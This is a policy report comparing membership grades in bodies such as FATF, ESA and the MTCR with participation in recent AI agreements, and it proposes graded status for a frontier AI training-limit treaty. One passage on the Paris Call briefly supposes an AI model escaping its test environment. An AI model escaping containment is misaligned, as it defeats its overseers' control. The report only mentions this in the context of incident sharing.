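The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, examines a country before making it an observer and again before admitting it as a member. Under FATF's published membership procedure, a country first makes a written commitment at ministerial level, endorsing the recommendations, including later amendments, and agreeing to an evaluation of how well it applies them.

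A delegation that includes FATF's president then visits the country. It checks the commitment with ministers and members of parliament, and judges whether the country could pass an evaluation and comply satisfactorily within three years. The essential requirements include making money laundering a crime, identifying bank customers and reporting suspicious transactions. If the report is favourable, the plenary may invite the country to join as an observer from its next meeting. Otherwise it can appoint a group of members to advise on when the country will be ready.

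Countries that enter this procedure have often become members fairly quickly. Israel went from observer to member in about three years (2016 to 2018), Saudi Arabia in four (2015 to 2019), Indonesia in five (2018 to 2023) and India in four (2006 to 2010). China had joined in 2007 and did not block India's admission, so its opposition to India in the Nuclear Suppliers Group is not part of a general policy of keeping India out of international bodies.

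Selection explains much of FATF's high success rate, since FATF invites only countries it expects to pass. Candidates also have other reasons to improve their laws, because FATF and its regional partners evaluate non-members too, and a country that does badly can end up on a public list that makes banks wary of dealing with it. Even so, the evaluation gives a candidate a definite task and gives members a common basis for judging it, and the MTCR has neither for its adherents.

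FATF keeps this path to membership separate from the status of observer organisations, which are not preparing to join. In October 2025 it approved a policy that requires these organisations to report on what they contribute to its work, so they have to justify their seats through those contributions.

### Cyprus and the European Space Agency

A state usually signs a basic cooperation agreement with the European Space Agency (ESA), becomes a "cooperating state" with a small programme of projects, and may then become an associate and finally a member. Cyprus signed its first agreement in 2009 and became a cooperating state in 2016. ESA's members unanimously approved its promotion to associate, and Cyprus signed the agreement in October 2025, according to Cyprus Mail. The agreement took effect on 17 March 2026 and lasts seven years. Kiprinform's *Cyprus becomes associate member of the European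 Space Agency* (2026) reports that both sides had first assessed the country's space sector favourably, and that Cyprus can now take part in ESA's optional programmes.

At the signing, the Cypriot deputy minister for research, Nicodemos Damianou, said that progress since 2009 had often been slow because of circumstances outside the government's direct control. He said most of the important steps had come in the previous five years, including a space law and a research centre that opened in 2024. This partly supports the stepping-stone account, since Cyprus built up its institutions while it had partial status. It also suggests that many years of partial status achieved little on their own.

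Other states have moved through ESA's grades at different speeds. Slovenia became a cooperating state in 2010, an associate in 2016 and a member in 2025. Estonia skipped the associate stage and joined in 2015, six years after becoming a cooperating state. Canada has taken part under cooperation agreements since 1979 without ever becoming a member, so a state can also be content to keep partial status.

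Estonia joined ESA in the same year its efforts to join the MTCR failed. The same government applied to both, so its general ability to prepare for membership cannot explain the difference. ESA's members had less reason to refuse, because a new member contributes money and ESA places contracts in each country roughly in proportion to what that country pays. Russia is also an MTCR partner but has no vote in ESA.

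### Which features go with movement

| | WTO | FATF | ESA | MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time limit** | Five years to start talks, none to finish | Ready for evaluation within about three years | Seven years for Cyprus's associate agreement, with no duty to join afterwards | None |
| **Test** | Terms negotiated with members | Evaluation against published standards | Assessment of the state's space sector | Partners' judgement of export controls and non-proliferation record |
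| **Who decides** | Members, by consensus | Plenary, by consensus | Members, unanimously | Partners, by consensus |
| **Outcomes** | 14 of 31 observers from 2006 joined by the end of 2024 | Israel, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia joined in three to five years | Slovenia a member after 15 years, Cyprus an associate after ten | None of the four formal adherents has joined |

Deadlines seem to make states apply sooner, but they do not reliably lead to membership. A time limit on the applicant does not oblige existing members to decide. WTO observers can spend decades negotiating, and CERN let Slovenia exceed a five-year limit by about three years.

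Published criteria help a candidate become a full member when existing members treat meeting them as nearly sufficient, as FATF members appear to do. The MTCR also publishes the factors its partners consider, and Estonia seems to satisfy them, but one partner's objection is enough to keep it out.

Benefits reserved for members affect whether a state wants to join. They help explain why governments persist with WTO negotiations for 20 years, and perhaps why Saudi Arabia joined GPAI only eight months after adhering to the OECD AI Principles. India's long campaign to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group shows that status and a share in rule-making can be enough to attract a state that already has the trade benefits.

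The evidence for all three features is weak. The bodies differ in subject, size, cost and rules, and none has tried a deadline or a published test on only some candidates. Comparing one country's results across bodies is more convincing, because its government and laws stay roughly the same. India and Estonia each joined some bodies and failed to join another at about the same time, and in both cases the existing members seem to be the main reason for the difference. If so, adding deadlines or benefits to adherence would do little for a state like Estonia unless the partners also changed how they admit members. Such a change is difficult even where the rules allow it. For example, the WTO's founding agreement lets members vote on accessions, but they still decide by consensus.

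## Partial participation in AI agreements since 2023

AI agreements are too new to show whether partial status leads to full membership. The G7's Hiroshima Process, the oldest one discussed here, began in 2023, and the two treaties had apparently not entered into force by early December 2026. But the agreements' texts show which positions governments have created for outsiders and what those positions offer.

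Five agreements distinguish between kinds of participant. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is a human rights treaty on AI. The Hiroshima Process produced voluntary rules for companies that develop advanced AI. Pax Silica is an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a body that China proposed and will host. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a declaration that both governments and companies signed in November 2026.

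| | Who decides | Who may attend without deciding | Who follows the rules without deciding | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework Convention** | The parties, with the Council of Europe's members controlling amendments | Not yet settled | Nobody formally, though parties outside the Council have less say over amendments | The chance of an invitation to join |
| **Hiroshima Process** | The G7 | Friends Group countries, at the group's own meetings | Companies that volunteer to apply the code | Exchanges on policy |
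| **Pax Silica** | The signatories | Non-signing participants and guests | Nobody | A voice in talks on supply chains |
| **WAICO** | A council of all members | Observers the council admits | Nobody formally | Depends on rules not yet written |
| **Paris Call** | No standing body | Governments invited to the launch | Nobody, since signatories make their own commitments | Published test results |

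The table leaves out the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, because its founding mission statement provides only for members. Other countries can still benefit from its work. Signatories of the Paris Call expect existing networks like this one to make evaluation methods and results more accessible across regions, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

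### Who can join the Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. In May 2024 it adopted a convention on AI, which CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The convention requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI systems respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

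BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* lists 11 non-member countries among the negotiators, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, alongside the Council of Europe's 46 members and the EU. Companies, academics and civil society groups took part as observers. From early 2023, however, governments drafted the treaty in a group that excluded civil society, reportedly because the United States wanted to keep its negotiating positions private.

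Non-member countries could argue over the wording, but only the organisation's members sit on the Committee of Ministers, which adopted the final text (Council of Europe (2024)). Article 30 of the convention lets any state that took part in the negotiations, including non-members, sign and ratify it without anyone's approval.

Other states face a much harder route under Article 31. The Committee of Ministers can invite them to join only after the convention is in force, and only if every party agrees. A single party could therefore keep out Kenya or India, whereas Japan can join whenever its parliament is ready. BABL AI's statement that any country in the world can join is too simple. At Kampala, the United States found that arriving late made it hard to change a text. States that missed the negotiations on this convention also lost their automatic right to join.

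A party from outside Europe will not have quite the same rights as a European one. Under Article 28, a party may propose an amendment, but the Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve it, and the amendment takes effect only once all parties have accepted it. Japan could therefore block an amendment it disliked, which Peru cannot do when the OECD Council revises the AI Principles. But Japan would have no vote on whether to approve an amendment it wanted. It would also have to help pay for the parties' meetings, in an amount agreed with the Committee of Ministers.

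Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention. The article provides for public hearings but does not mention observers. The parties are supposed to adopt rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. Those rules will presumably determine whether a signatory that has not ratified, such as the United States, can attend, speak or see documents.

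### Ratifications so far

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). This ratification counts towards the five but not the three, since the EU is not a member. The EU also acted for its 27 member states, so the three will probably have to come from the Council's other 19 members, such as Britain, Norway or Ukraine.

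Armenia signed the convention in January 2026 and Albania in June, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which also shows that Canada, Israel and Japan had signed but not ratified. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, wrote in August that no state had ratified the convention. He overlooked the EU's ratification, but his account suggests that few if any others had ratified it. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it could hardly have been in force before December.

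### Did the non-members weaken the convention?

The convention's treatment of private companies is the best evidence in any of these agreements that outsiders weakened the rules. Under Article 3, a party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, including those that develop frontier AI, it can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. Each party declares which it has chosen, and the EU made its declaration when it ratified.

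During the negotiations the United States pressed for a text that would not automatically cover private companies, and it largely succeeded. It signed in September 2024 but has not ratified. Similarly, exporters in the Cartagena negotiations won softer rules on grain, and most then stayed outside the protocol.

The non-members are less clearly to blame than that sequence implies, because some members of the Council of Europe also wanted flexibility. Britain, for example, has no general AI law and had its own reasons to avoid a strict rule. The members alone decided in the Committee of Ministers, so they could have adopted a tougher text without American consent. They seem to have preferred a treaty that the United States, which has the largest AI companies, might join. The pressure for a weaker text therefore came from how much the members valued American participation, and it would have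 existed even if the American delegation had not attended the negotiations.

### Friends of the Hiroshima Process

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The seven governments and the EU wrote these texts, and no other country had a vote on them. Japan created the Friends Group for other countries the next year. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* reports that at least 49 countries and regions had joined when Prime Minister Kishida announced the group in May 2024. By October 2025 the group had 57 countries and one region, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025).

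Whether these countries are adherents depends on which description one uses. Kishida said that the members and Japan would work to implement the principles and the code, which sounds like a promise to follow rules from outside. But *Supporters* (2025), the official list of members from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, defines the group as a "voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit" of the process, and a country can support the spirit of a code without promising to do anything it requires.

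The content of the code is another reason why "supporter" is a more accurate word than "adherent" for a Friends Group member. The code covers how developers should test their systems, report problems and protect their models against theft. Most countries in the group have no company that trains frontier models, so they have little conduct to change. Unlike an MTCR adherent, a Friends Group member has no control list to write into its own law, and nothing in the group's definition commits members to future versions of the code.

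Companies come closer to adherence than the countries do. Under a scheme that the G7 launched in February 2025, organisations that voluntarily commit to the code report on how they apply it (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *News & Updates*). Such a company follows a text that governments wrote, has no vote on changing it and reports on its own conduct, so it would meet the definition of an adherent if the definition did not require a state. However, the reports are the company's own description of what it does, much like the policies that governments send to the OECD.

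Countries mostly gain contacts from the Friends Group. They first met in person in Tokyo in February 2025. *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists talks by international organisations, a session on the new reporting scheme, and site visits involving the electronics company NEC and a national research institute. On the second day, members presented their own AI policies. Japan also set up a Partners' Community for organisations, which had 26 members by October. None of this gave participants a say in the code, but a government that wanted to influence the G7 would know whom to contact.

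### Attending Pax Silica without signing

The United States launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025 to make the supply of minerals, chips and computing equipment less dependent on countries it does not trust, above all China. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the first to sign. The declaration is a political commitment to cooperate on investment and supply chain security, and does not oblige anyone to restrict particular exports.

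The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part in the launch without signing, while Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD contributed as guests. These participants resemble observers, but the organisers chose them for what they could contribute, and no rule entitled them to attend. The Emirates signed in January 2026, soon after Qatar. India signed in February without having attended the launch, so attendance was not a requirement for signing.

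The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign at the launch, which mattered more than how many others did. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Israel and China are similarly missing from the MTCR's list of adherents. Taiwan did not sign because most governments do not recognise it as a state and avoid signing agreements with it. A guest seat let its officials take part in the discussion without raising the question of its statehood.

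### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO, with the UN Secretary-General present, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the number of signatories at 38.

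These countries are signatories in treaty law for now, although the ministry calls them founding members. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect, and in November China became the first country to approve it. Until two more do so, the organisation has no council, budget or voting members.

The WAICO agreement opens membership to all states, subject to the council's approval, and Magliveras found no entry criteria in it. The council may also give observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The agreement has no associate status and no procedure for adhering to its rules without joining.

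Because membership is so accessible, observer status will mainly interest governments that could join but would prefer not to. A member pays an annual contribution, lends its name to an organisation that China leads, and must give a year's notice before leaving. An observer could learn about the organisation's plans for technical standards without these commitments. How much it learns will depend on rules of procedure that the council has not yet written.

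The voting rule protects the organisation from the deadlock that has paralysed the MTCR. If the council cannot reach consensus, a proposal passes with two thirds of the members present and voting, provided that at least two thirds of all members attend. If all 38 signatories joined, 26 would have to be present, and 18 of those could carry a decision if nobody abstained. China has no veto under this procedure, so the other members could in principle outvote it.

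The same rule looks strange in a very small organisation. Magliveras points out that WAICO could begin with three members, and a meeting of two would then be valid. He adds that a single vote could carry a decision, but that is true only if the other member present abstains, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. The underlying worry is sound, since a few early members could write the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before most signatories had ratified.

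Formal equality may also matter less than money and technology. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. One of WAICO's functions is to align governance rules and technical standards. If China drafts the standards and supplies the systems built to them, a member such as Laos or Lesotho could vote in the council and still be in much the same position as an adherent. The OECD tax negotiations had a similar result, even though over a hundred associates took part on an equal footing.

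The WAICO agreement also allows outside governments, companies and individuals to fund its work if WAICO's council approves their contributions and these do not distort the organisation's purposes. The Arctic Council has a firmer rule, which limits the share of a project's funding that an observer can provide. WAICO's members will have to judge each contribution separately, which may be awkward when the donor is a large AI company from the host country.

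Many signatories also belong to other groups. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Framework Convention. Senegal, Brazil and Serbia are in both WAICO and the OECD's Global Partnership on AI. These choices have few drawbacks as long as neither organisation imposes rules that conflict with the other's.

### The Paris Call and companies that sign beside states

President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that about 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

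It is unclear exactly who endorsed the declaration, because the published lists differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but has only nine companies because it omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remains open to new endorsements, which could account for the extra countries but not for the missing company.

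The declaration's text also varies between versions. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need immediate results. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. Verification is among the most disputed subjects in AI governance, though one word in a non-binding declaration may not matter much. Declarations like this one usually have no depositary, the office that keeps a treaty's authentic text and records who has accepted it.

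The companies are most simply described as co-signatories with separate duties, a position that matches none of the statuses defined earlier. Unlike observers, they accepted commitments of their own, and unlike adherents, they signed the same document as the governments on the same day. They cannot be parties in the Vienna Convention's sense, because they are not states.

The declaration assigns those duties by role:

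- Developers commit to disclose what their models can do and what risks they pose, and to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also commit to have ways of shutting down models that they control, including during training and internal use.
- Policy makers recognise that the law should clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, and they commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels.
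- Both groups, along with researchers, commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about serious incidents.

A company's commitment can cover conduct that its own government has not agreed to regulate. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have promised shutdown mechanisms in a declaration that the United States did not sign. French or Canadian officials could not require those mechanisms at a data centre in Texas. But each company can reinterpret or withdraw its promise, and the promise does not cover Google or Meta. A state that signs can at least pass a law that covers every developer on its territory.

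The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks effective enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Some of the qualifying phrases, such as the one about appropriate and proportionate testing, are what one would expect if the drafters needed the companies it covers to sign. But without earlier drafts, people outside the negotiations cannot tell whether the companies asked for those phrases or the governments offered them.

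The civil society organisations have the least defined role. Canada lists LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri as signatories, while Stanciuc describes LawZero as one of the research groups supporting the declaration. Researchers share the general commitments, but the text gives them no separate duties and no right to check whether the companies keep their commitments.

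### How much these bodies have had to protect

Dilution is a problem only for a body with decisions to delay or secrets to leak, and these agreements have produced very few of either. The Conference of the Parties to the Framework Convention and the WAICO council apparently had not met by early December 2026. The Hiroshima code, Pax Silica and the Paris Call are voluntary. No state has yet vetoed a binding AI rule under any of these agreements, so they provide no evidence on whether admitting more participants makes such rules harder to adopt.

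For the same reason, their rapid growth is poor evidence. The Friends Group added about nine participants in 17 months, and WAICO went from 29 signatories to 38 in four months. States join quickly when joining adds no obligations. The Framework Convention, the only agreement here that would place legal duties on governments' own use of AI, has many signatures but hardly any ratifications.

Most of the information these groups share is also public or harmless. Friends Group countries present policies that they have usually already published. The safety institutes' first joint exercise, in 2024, tested a version of Meta's Llama model, which anyone could download. An indiscreet participant could have done little damage in either setting. The strongest evidence that confidentiality matters is that governments excluded civil society from the drafting of the Framework Convention, but they did so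 to protect their negotiating positions rather than technical secrets.

The Paris Call could raise a harder question about who receives sensitive information. Its signatories agreed to publish only the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations, which implies that someone will hold the sensitive ones. They also want to share timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI systems. A warning that a model had escaped its test environment might reveal a weakness that attackers could exploit, or help a competitor. The declaration mentions sharing within and between governments and companies, but it does not specify which signatories would receive which warnings. So far, the signatories have agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

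## The case for graded participation in a frontier AI agreement

An agreement that limited the training of frontier AI models would have much more to protect than the AI agreements governments have signed so far. Officials would have to set the limit, tighten it quickly if models became more dangerous, and read inspection reports from data centres in rival countries. The limit would fail if a state with enough chips ignored it, so the agreement would need wide compliance as well as quick decisions.

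Graded participation is one way to pursue both. A small core takes the decisions, and other states take part as observers, adherents or associates. The case for doing this with frontier AI has five premises:

1. A body can give a state duties and benefits without giving it a vote.
2. A frontier AI agreement needs many states to follow its rules but fewer to decide them.
3. States outside the core will accept duties without a vote if they gain enough in return.
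4. The core can keep its decisions and secrets to itself.
5. Partial status will not tempt states that the agreement needs as full members to stay outside.

### Who decides in the published proposals

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform). That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs above a hundredth of that limit would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. States would also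 have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility.

The two governments would form an executive council that decides by consensus, and they could admit other states to it. The remaining parties would accept the same limits and inspections but have no vote, although the council could invite some of them to join its debates and see sensitive information. If Kenya became a party, it would be in much the same position as an adherent, except that its obligations would be legally binding.

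The website of the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with similar limits but much broader governance. Every party has one vote in a conference that sets policy and the budget. A 15-seat council supervises inspections. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have permanent seats on it, and the other ten seats are elected.

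In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional treaty that would let companies train powerful models if they passed safety audits. They think it would need both the United States and China as parties. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold for audits, and if they found an unacceptable risk, the parties would have to pause the model's development. A state without an institute would have little influence over either decision. The review also describes a plan by Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify states. Certified states would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

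Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead proposes that countries jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries that stopped training frontier models would be "in good standing" and receive cheap access to the project's models, permission to trade in AI products and a share of the equity. This status is the closest published equivalent to that of a recognised adherent.

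Forethought based its proposed voting rules on those of Intelsat, an international organisation that built a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would not fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes beyond the American share, so the United States needed some European support.

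| Proposal | Who decides | Decision rule | Position of other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States, China and any states they admit | Consensus | Parties follow the limits without a vote; non-parties normally cannot buy AI chips |
| If Anyone Builds It | All parties, and a council of 15 | One vote each, usually by majority | Non-parties normally cannot buy AI chips |
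| Scholefield and colleagues | National AI safety institutes | Institutes set the threshold and assess models | Trade and shared benefits encourage them to join |
| Forethought | The founders and other investing countries | 52% of votes for the United States; major decisions need two thirds of votes and six of the nine founders | Benefits for countries in good standing; no AI trade for the rest |

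### Duties without a vote

Existing bodies separate duties from votes. MTCR adherents, for instance, follow export rules they did not write. Financial benefits can also be separated from votes. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that companies with shareholders in many countries develop AGI, which could spread the profits without giving every government a vote.

Frontier AI is harder because the rules would keep changing. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the training limit immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk. After that, the change would need the council's approval. The technical body could also redefine which AI research is prohibited, subject to a veto by either council member. An adherent would promise to follow the core's later decisions on a subject that might affect its whole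 economy.

An agreement could narrow that promise by letting a state accept any training limit between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but decide for itself on each new research ban, as Norway does on each new EU law. A state that refused a ban would lose some benefits. This would slow the core down on research bans, but not on the training limit, where speed matters most. The premise is therefore sound for concrete duties, such as registering chips and admitting inspectors, and weaker for open-ended ones.

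### How many states must follow the rules

A training limit does not work if someone can exceed it in a country that ignores it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that inspectors must control all computing capacity large enough to break an agreement, wherever it is. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. China has about 1.1 million of the rest, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

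The number of states that matter would also grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that requires 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would require less than 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> in three years, which many more countries could afford. The proposed research restrictions are meant to slow this trend, but they would also have to apply widely.

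It is less obvious that only a few states should decide. Each extra full member makes consensus harder to reach, but a larger body can decide quickly by majority. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the council would vote on an urgent change to the training limit if its members could not reach consensus within 24 hours. The main difficulty is that the United States or China could lose a majority vote, and neither seems likely to accept inspections of its data centres that it opposed. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the council's consensus to inspect a suspected site, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory.

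But a core of two states is probably too small. MIRI's governance team describes Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players because they control crucial parts of the chip supply chain. A state that could wreck an agreement by refusing to cooperate has little reason to accept a position without influence. Forethought addresses this by including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea among the founding members it proposes. The premise still holds if "fewer" means perhaps ten states, including those that supply the chips.

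### What outsiders would gain

An agreement that prevented a catastrophe would benefit every state, including those that had promised nothing. Safety alone therefore gives a government little reason to accept inspections, so the core members would have to offer something they could withhold. AI chips are the obvious choice because so few companies can make them. MIRI's team also proposes access to the members' computing clusters, technical assistance, and help with the cost of monitoring, which especially burdens small economies.

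Critics could reply that core members would be offering relief from a penalty they had created. Countries can buy many AI chips today without accepting a training limit. If core members cut off those sales and then restored them to states that accepted the limit, governments might comply resentfully and look for other suppliers. China made its missile promises under threat of American sanctions, and they are not an encouraging precedent.

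Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons similarly accept inspections and in return can use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The treaty has lasted for more than half a century, although North Korea left and built a bomb. So outsiders may well accept duties without a vote, but only while the core members control something they need. A rival chip industry outside the agreement would weaken the bargain, which is another reason to include China.

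### Chip sales to recognised adherents

Both MIRI's draft agreement and the If Anyone Builds It draft divide states into parties and non-parties. Parties could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to non-parties would face a presumption of denial. Sales of chip-making equipment would need specific approval even between parties.

Taiwan does not fit this division. It is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could adhere to an AI agreement in a similar way, by declaring that it considers itself bound and accepting inspections. But it would still be a non-party, and the draft has no exception for adherents. A sale of machines by the Dutch company ASML to TSMC, Taiwan's leading chip maker, would face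 the same presumption of denial as a sale to a country that had made no commitments.

Extending the right to buy chips and equipment to recognised adherents would solve this problem. It would also give other states a reason to accept inspections if they could not sign a treaty or their parliaments were unlikely to ratify one.

The change would make full adherence almost as valuable as being an ordinary party, because most parties to the MIRI agreement would have no vote. It might even be more valuable, because an adherent that could cancel its declaration would keep the chips it had bought, while a party that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters. The US Congress closed a comparable gap when it limited the protection from American sanctions that new adherents to the missile control regime had. An AI agreement would need to hold adherents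 to the same inspections, resale rules and exit terms as parties before it let them buy chips.

### Decisions and secrets

An agreement would produce sensitive information, including chip locations, model test results and details of prohibited research. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body share everything it learns with the United States and China, and much less with other parties. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise suggests that representatives of only certain signatory countries might staff the body that checks compliance.

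A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to stop a multilateral project from spreading the technology. Partial participants add less to this risk than full members do, because they need less information. A country that hosts a data centre needs to know whether the site passed inspection, but not the test results of an American model.

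The greatest exposure would be within the core, because American and Chinese inspectors would see each other's data centres. Graded participation could probably keep the core's secrets from most adherents, but it would not protect core members from one another, and they would have to accept losing some secrets. Technology may eventually help by letting inspectors check how a chip is used without seeing the data on it, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that such methods do not yet exist at the quality international proposals need.

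### The temptation to stay outside

France might reasonably prefer to be a recognised adherent if that status let it buy chips, avoid most of the burdens of full membership and leave more easily. But France has a frontier developer, so other members would want it in the core. The draft by Scher and colleagues strengthens the incentive to choose adherent status, because only council members pay for the regular budget.

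Evidence from other bodies is mixed on how strongly states would be tempted to settle for partial status. India sought full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group after it had gained the main trade benefits, but some states have been content with partial status for decades. It would be safer to base a state's status on its AI resources, so that it cannot choose the least demanding one. A state with a frontier developer, or with more than a certain number of chips, would lose the right to buy more chips unless it became a full member.

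This rule would not work on a state that could make its own chips, so it could not force the United States or China to join. It would also fail if the core refused to admit a state that qualified, as the MTCR's partners have done with Estonia. The last premise is the weakest of the five because it depends on the core both imposing the rule and admitting states that qualify.

### Why a declaration is not enough

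A declaration is enough for the OECD AI Principles, because governments carry them out through public laws and strategies, and little harm follows if they do it poorly. A training limit needs more than a declaration, because a single violation could defeat its purpose and people outside the data center might not notice.

Going by figures in two of the proposals, a government could declare that it was following the limit, break it within days and remain hard to catch from space. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP under optimistic but realistic conditions. At the same efficiency, 1,600 chips would take about a week. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only if they hold more than about 10,000 such chips.

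| Duty | What a declaration shows | Further checks |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt published principles | Most of what matters, since laws and policies are public | Occasional outside reviews |
| Control chip exports | That the state has suitable laws | Sales and customs records |
| Register large chip clusters | What the state admits to having | Sales records, power use and site visits |
| Stay below the training limit | Very little | Continuous monitoring and inspections at short notice |
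| Stop prohibited research | Very little | Interviews, auditors and protection for whistleblowers |

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and six include inspections of suspected sites at short notice. Research is harder to inspect than training because a few people can do some of it with ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that researchers usually need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can advance the frontier, which makes the task more manageable.

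Self-declared adherence is still enough for a country with no large clusters, as long as chip sellers report any big purchases. Once the country starts to acquire chips, the core members should recognise it as an adherent only after an inspection.

### A hypothetical agreement

Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Two states with frontier developers form its core. A third makes most of the world's AI chips. A fourth hosts large data centres that foreign companies use to run existing models, and a fifth has neither chips nor developers.

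| | Developer states | Chip maker | Data-centre host | State with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Full members | Associate | Recognised adherent | Observer |
| **Duties** | Obey the limit, accept each other's inspectors and pay most costs | Obey the limit, track every chip and sell only to approved buyers | Obey the limit, register clusters and admit inspectors within 24 hours | Keep meetings confidential |
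| **Benefits** | A veto on major decisions | Chip-making equipment and a vote on production and export rules | AI chips and a right to comment on new rules | Remote use of permitted models and training for officials |
| **Information** | All inspection reports and model tests | Production and sales records | Results from its own sites and the reasons for rule changes | Open meetings and published reports |
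| **Route up** | None | Full membership if it gains a frontier developer, or at a review every three years | Associate status after three years of satisfactory inspections | Recognised adherence after an inspection |
| **Route out** | 12 months' notice, with large clusters disabled | 12 months' notice, after which equipment sales stop | 12 months' notice, with large clusters disabled | At any time |

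The chip maker votes on the subject where it has power and bears most of the cost, much as an OECD Associate takes part only in the work it has joined. The observer has few duties because it can do little harm. To build a large data centre, it would first have to become a recognised adherent.

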